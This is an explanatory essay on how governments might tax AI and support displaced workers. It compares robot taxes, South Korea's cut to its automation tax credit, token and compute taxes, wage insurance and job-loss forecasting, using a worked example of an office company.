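The case for taxing AI starts with governments' dependence on taxing wages. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor. US payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare come to 15.3% of a $60,000 salary, so the 100 lost jobs would cost the government $918,000 a year, plus income tax, unless other employers created jobs to replace them. The leading AI companies pay no federal corporate income tax that could offset this loss, because they do not make a profit.

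A tax that charges each firm for the harm its automation does to others does need a measure of replacement. Falk and Tsoukalas argue for such a tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* because firms that automate ignore the spending that other firms lose, as Santens (2026) explains in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*. Depending on the unit, the office company would owe tax on 33, 100 or 200 workers, or on more people than it has ever employed. The right number is at most 100, because only lost pay reduces what workers can spend.

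### Robot taxes and South Korea's tax credit

Supporters of a robot tax want to correct a bias in the tax system. A company pays payroll tax when it hires someone but can deduct the cost of buying a robot. Bill Gates argued in August 2026 that the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*).

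The closest thing to a real test comes from South Korea, which had long given companies a tax credit for automation equipment. In 2017 the government decided to cut the credit starting in 2018, from 5% of the cost to 3% for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small firms kept 7%. A medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on robots therefore got $3,000 off its tax bill instead of $5,000. The cut worked like a 2% tax on robots, although South Korea still subsidized them.

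Braun and four co-authors studied the reform in a chapter of Braun's *Essays on the Real Effects of Taxation* (2026) by comparing South Korean industries with the same industries in Japan. They found that robot installations fell by 28% relative to Japan. That is a very large response to a price change of about 2%, so some of the fall may come from other differences between the two countries. However, within South Korea, installations also fell more in industries where the reform affected more firms.

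The effect on jobs is less clear. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues wrote in the abstract of *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (2025) that affected firms increased employment. But in the dissertation, the average effect on employment is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only firms with enough cash hired more people. Firms that were short of cash invested less. Braun cites another study of the reform, in which Kang and colleagues found that employment rose by about 3.8% at firms with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell.

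A result like this, measured in robots, can be converted into a rough number of jobs saved. South Korea installs about 30,000 robots a year, so a 28% cut would be 8,400 robots. At the US estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot, the reform would have saved about 28,000 jobs in a year. That is less than 1% of the country's manufacturing jobs, probably too few for the study to confirm or rule out. The US estimate also may not apply to South Korea.

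A robot tax would also need a legal definition of a robot. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks, "What counts as one robot?" If a government used the IFR's definition, a manufacturer could avoid the tax by buying a machine that does one job and cannot be reprogrammed. Cutting a tax credit largely avoids this problem, because companies that want the credit have a reason to declare their equipment. Neither policy would affect the office company, which replaced a fifth of its work without buying a robot.

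### What economists say about taxing automation

The standard argument against these taxes is that they make production wasteful. Suppose AI can do a task for $100 and a person can do it for $120. With a 30% tax, the AI costs $130, so the firm hires the person. The economy now uses $120 of resources for something it could have had for $100, and the government collects nothing. The principle behind this example, production efficiency, implies that governments should tax what people buy for themselves and leave firms free to choose the cheapest way of making it.

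The principle assumes that the government has other good ways to help people who lose out. In practice, income taxes reduce people's incentive to work, so a small tax on machines can be a useful addition if it narrows the wage gap. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that it is best to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are still working. The tax should be zero after they retire, because younger people can choose their occupation with robots in mind.

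Costinot and Werning estimate that, given current US income taxes, a robot tax should be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. South Korea's two-point cut falls inside that range. Their paper *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* also shows that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads and inequality grows. Its formulas use evidence on how new technology changes the distribution of wages, so a government that raised its robot tax in line with robot density would be using the wrong measure.

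*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI. In the paper's model, taxing AI becomes optimal when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. A statistical agency could watch for this in data on occupation changes, without estimating how much work AI has replaced.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applies the principle of production efficiency to the current proposals. As long as people remain the main consumers, it recommends taxing AI services at final use and exempting businesses. It reserves taxes on robots and computing hardware mainly for a later stage, when autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for their own purposes. In the simplest version of its model, the best annual tax on those systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount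 the future, commonly about 4%.

Korinek and Stiglitz describe an exception. If helping displaced workers through taxes and benefits is expensive, it can make sense to tax technology that replaces people, so that companies develop technology that assists them instead. The argument weakens as AI improves, because steering technology this way does little for workers once their labor has lost most of its value.

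### Taxing tokens and computing power

In August 2026 Rep. Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), an AI company would owe either 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise with unemployment. The bill uses the U-4 rate, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count (PolicyRisk, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*).

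If the office company's $2 million reflects the market value of its tokens, its AI supplier would owe the larger of $40,000 on the tokens and $60,000 on the revenue. The $60,000 would replace about a fifteenth of the $918,000 in lost payroll taxes. If the token price halves, the tax falls to $30,000, but the lost payroll taxes stay the same.

A fixed charge per token would raise the same amount from the same use if token prices fell. At 3 cents per million tokens, the company's use would bring in $60,000 whether the tokens cost $2 million or $1 million. But AI companies decide how to split text into tokens, and could cut their tax by making each token longer. The AI Daily Brief reports David Friedman's objection that providers already count the same text differently, and that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English. The charge would therefore tax a Mandarin customer service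 desk more heavily than an English one that does the same work.

In May, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposed counting both tokens and the computing power behind them. The tax would be the larger of two amounts, and the reason given in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog is to stop companies from gaming it by redefining a token. Using the tokens' value rather than their number should also help, since twice as many tokens at half the price are worth the same. At the starting rates, the token part matters only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which might happen if it gives many of them away or uses them itself.

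The most important disagreement is about whom to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt the office company and tax a person who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday. Casar wanted a higher rate for AI used by big corporations than for individual users. Korinek and Lockwood want to raise money with as little waste as possible, while Casar also wants to slow layoffs. He calls slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug".

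A 3% tax would hardly slow the office company's use of AI. The company saves $4 million a year, because its payroll falls by $6 million and it spends $2 million on AI. Even if the supplier passed on the whole tax, the company would pay only $60,000 more. A tax of about 200% would cancel the saving, but then the company would stop using AI and the tax would raise nothing. The tax mostly raises money at a low rate and mostly protects jobs at a very high one. At rates in between, it would change decisions only where AI is barely cheaper than a person, as with the $600 freelance project.

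Taxing computing power is more practical than taxing tokens because chips and electricity are easier to measure. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Rep. Andrea Salinas that would charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The money would go to programs such as affordable housing and public lands, so the tax does not have to match lost jobs.

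A tax on computing power should not be treated as a fixed amount per replaced worker, because the owner of a wasteful model would pay more than the owner of an efficient one that replaces the same people. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of AI performance falls about 92% a year. If computing power per task fell as fast, a tax that made up for a lost job's payroll taxes this year would make up for about a twelfth of them next year.

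### Retraining aimed by exposure scores

Exposure scores are especially useful to a government that wants to help workers because they are available before anyone loses a job. Retraining takes months or years, so waiting for layoffs means starting late. The scores are also public, cover nearly every occupation and do not depend on the reasons employers give for cutting jobs.

Not everyone with a high score will be harmed by AI. In the office company, the 900 who stayed have the same score as the 100 who left. If the government offers $2,500 of training to everyone there when AI arrives, it spends $2.5 million, including $250,000 on the people who leave, possibly for better jobs. The 100 people the company would have hired to replace them lose out, but they were never on its payroll. The same pattern appears in US payroll data.

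The size of the target group is as uncertain as the scores. With the 2023 ratings, between 5.5 million and 74.1 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, depending on how much weight the score gives to software that nobody has built yet. A $1 billion program would have $182 per person for the smaller group or $13 for the larger one. A government would do better to use the scores to advise students and new graduates about which kinds of entry-level work might become scarce, or to decide where to collect better data.

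Osmonbekov describes a bill by Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. This could help the 900 people who stayed at the office company adapt to their new tasks, but it wouldn't help anyone without a job.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If it covers half the loss, a clerk who goes from $60,000 to $45,000 receives $7,500 a year. The government needs to know only the two salaries. It doesn't need an exposure score or proof that AI caused the change, which would be nearly impossible to establish for one clerk. The insurance costs more because it also pays people who lost their jobs for other reasons, and it gives nothing to a graduate who has never had a salary. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for wage insurance among other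 policies in July 2026, according to Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*. Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, proposes similar insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

### Forecasting job losses from time horizons

Amodei has suggested that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) cites Amodei's warnings about unemployment in support of the bill. METR's chart of time horizons is an obvious starting point for turning such a warning into a forecast.

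Suppose the office company's work consists of one-hour tasks. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, an AI with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at about 90% of them. The company in the example still needs 900 of its 1,000 staff, but a forecaster might conclude from this success rate that it needs only 100. That forecast leaves out whether the company gives the tasks to AI, how messy they are, how long checking takes and what new work appears.

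The trend in the horizon is also misleading. If the horizon doubles to 80 hours, as it would in less than four months at the recent pace, the success rate on one-hour tasks rises from about 90% to 93%. The same forecaster would then predict 30 more job losses, while someone who assumed that job losses follow the horizon would double the forecast.

Time horizons are still useful for deciding when to prepare. They rose for years before payroll data showed any sign of AI, and a jobs program or an insurance scheme takes time to set up. Casar argues for having the infrastructure ready even if the crisis never comes, because being caught unprepared would be worse.

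The bill's rising tax rate is a good way to act on that argument, because Congress would not have to agree on a forecast first. But the trigger is blunt because it depends on the overall unemployment rate. If AI put 400,000 more Americans out of work, that rate would rise by about a quarter of a point, which might not push it past 5%. A recession unrelated to AI could raise it much more.

### Reading AI revenue as lost wages

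Revenue is a sensible tax base because companies already track it and it grows as AI spreads, even at AI companies that make no profit. Casar cites this growth as a reason to prefer an AI tax to ordinary corporate taxes. But a revenue tax can tax a company with thin margins as much as one with large profits.

In the press release from Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth defends the bill by saying that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, the tax "will raise little revenue". She treats AI revenue as a measure of lost wages. But a 3% tax on OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion would raise $1.5 billion a year even if every customer used AI only to help existing staff. If the law didn't specify an accounting method, counting sales through partners in full would increase that to $2.1 billion.

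The office company shows the opposite error. It pays $2 million for AI, but its staff lose $6 million in pay. A treasury that estimated lost payroll taxes as 15.3% of AI revenue would expect to lose $306,000, a third of the real amount. After the token price halves, its estimate would fall to $153,000.

A government that worries about its revenue should watch labor's share of national income instead. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise:

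Highest labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = *s* ÷ (1 + *ε* × *s*)

Here *s* is labor's share of income and *ε* measures how much people cut back their work when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5 and labor receives 60% of income, the maximum is about 46% of GDP. If labor's share falls to 30%, it falls to about 26%. Real tax rates are far below the maximum, but the calculation shows how a country's income can grow while the government's ability to tax work shrinks. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how many workers AI has replaced.

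### Which unit for which question

| Question | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI starting to reduce employment? | Hiring of young people in exposed occupations | Other causes can look the same |
| What should the government tax? | AI sales, electricity or final spending on AI | Does not follow job losses |
| Who needs help? | Each person's own record of jobs and pay | Misses people who were never hired |
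| What might happen in the next few years? | Time horizons and success rates on paid work, with data on use and time saved | Turning ability into jobs takes many assumptions |

For early warning, a government needs a measure that changes before the unemployment rate does. The first sign of change at the office company is that it stops hiring, which can happen while its total staff has barely fallen. Exposure scores show which occupations to compare, and for that the ranking of occupations matters more than whether a score is 0.5 or 0.6. An official who sees hiring fall in exposed jobs should check interest rates and demand before blaming AI.

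The best unit for a tax base depends on the purpose of the tax. Final spending on AI suits a government that wants revenue without distorting how companies work. AI sales to businesses suit one that accepts some waste to slow automation. Worker equivalents suit neither government, because an AI company could challenge the conversion rate in court, and estimates for the same 2 trillion tokens differ more than 30-fold.

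Aid is the only use that requires the government to know about individuals. Records of a person's jobs and pay can show a loss, and a separate program could reach graduates who have not found a first job. Several proposed laws would also require employers to report layoffs caused by AI, but the office company would not have to file a report because it laid nobody off.

Forecasting needs the most measures. A government could start with the tasks that AI completes at an acceptable standard, estimate how many companies will use it for them, and then subtract the time spent on checking and new work. For the office company, this takes the estimate from a 90% success rate to 20% of hours and then to 10% of jobs. Each step is uncertain, so the government should give a range for each one and check the forecast against payroll data every year.
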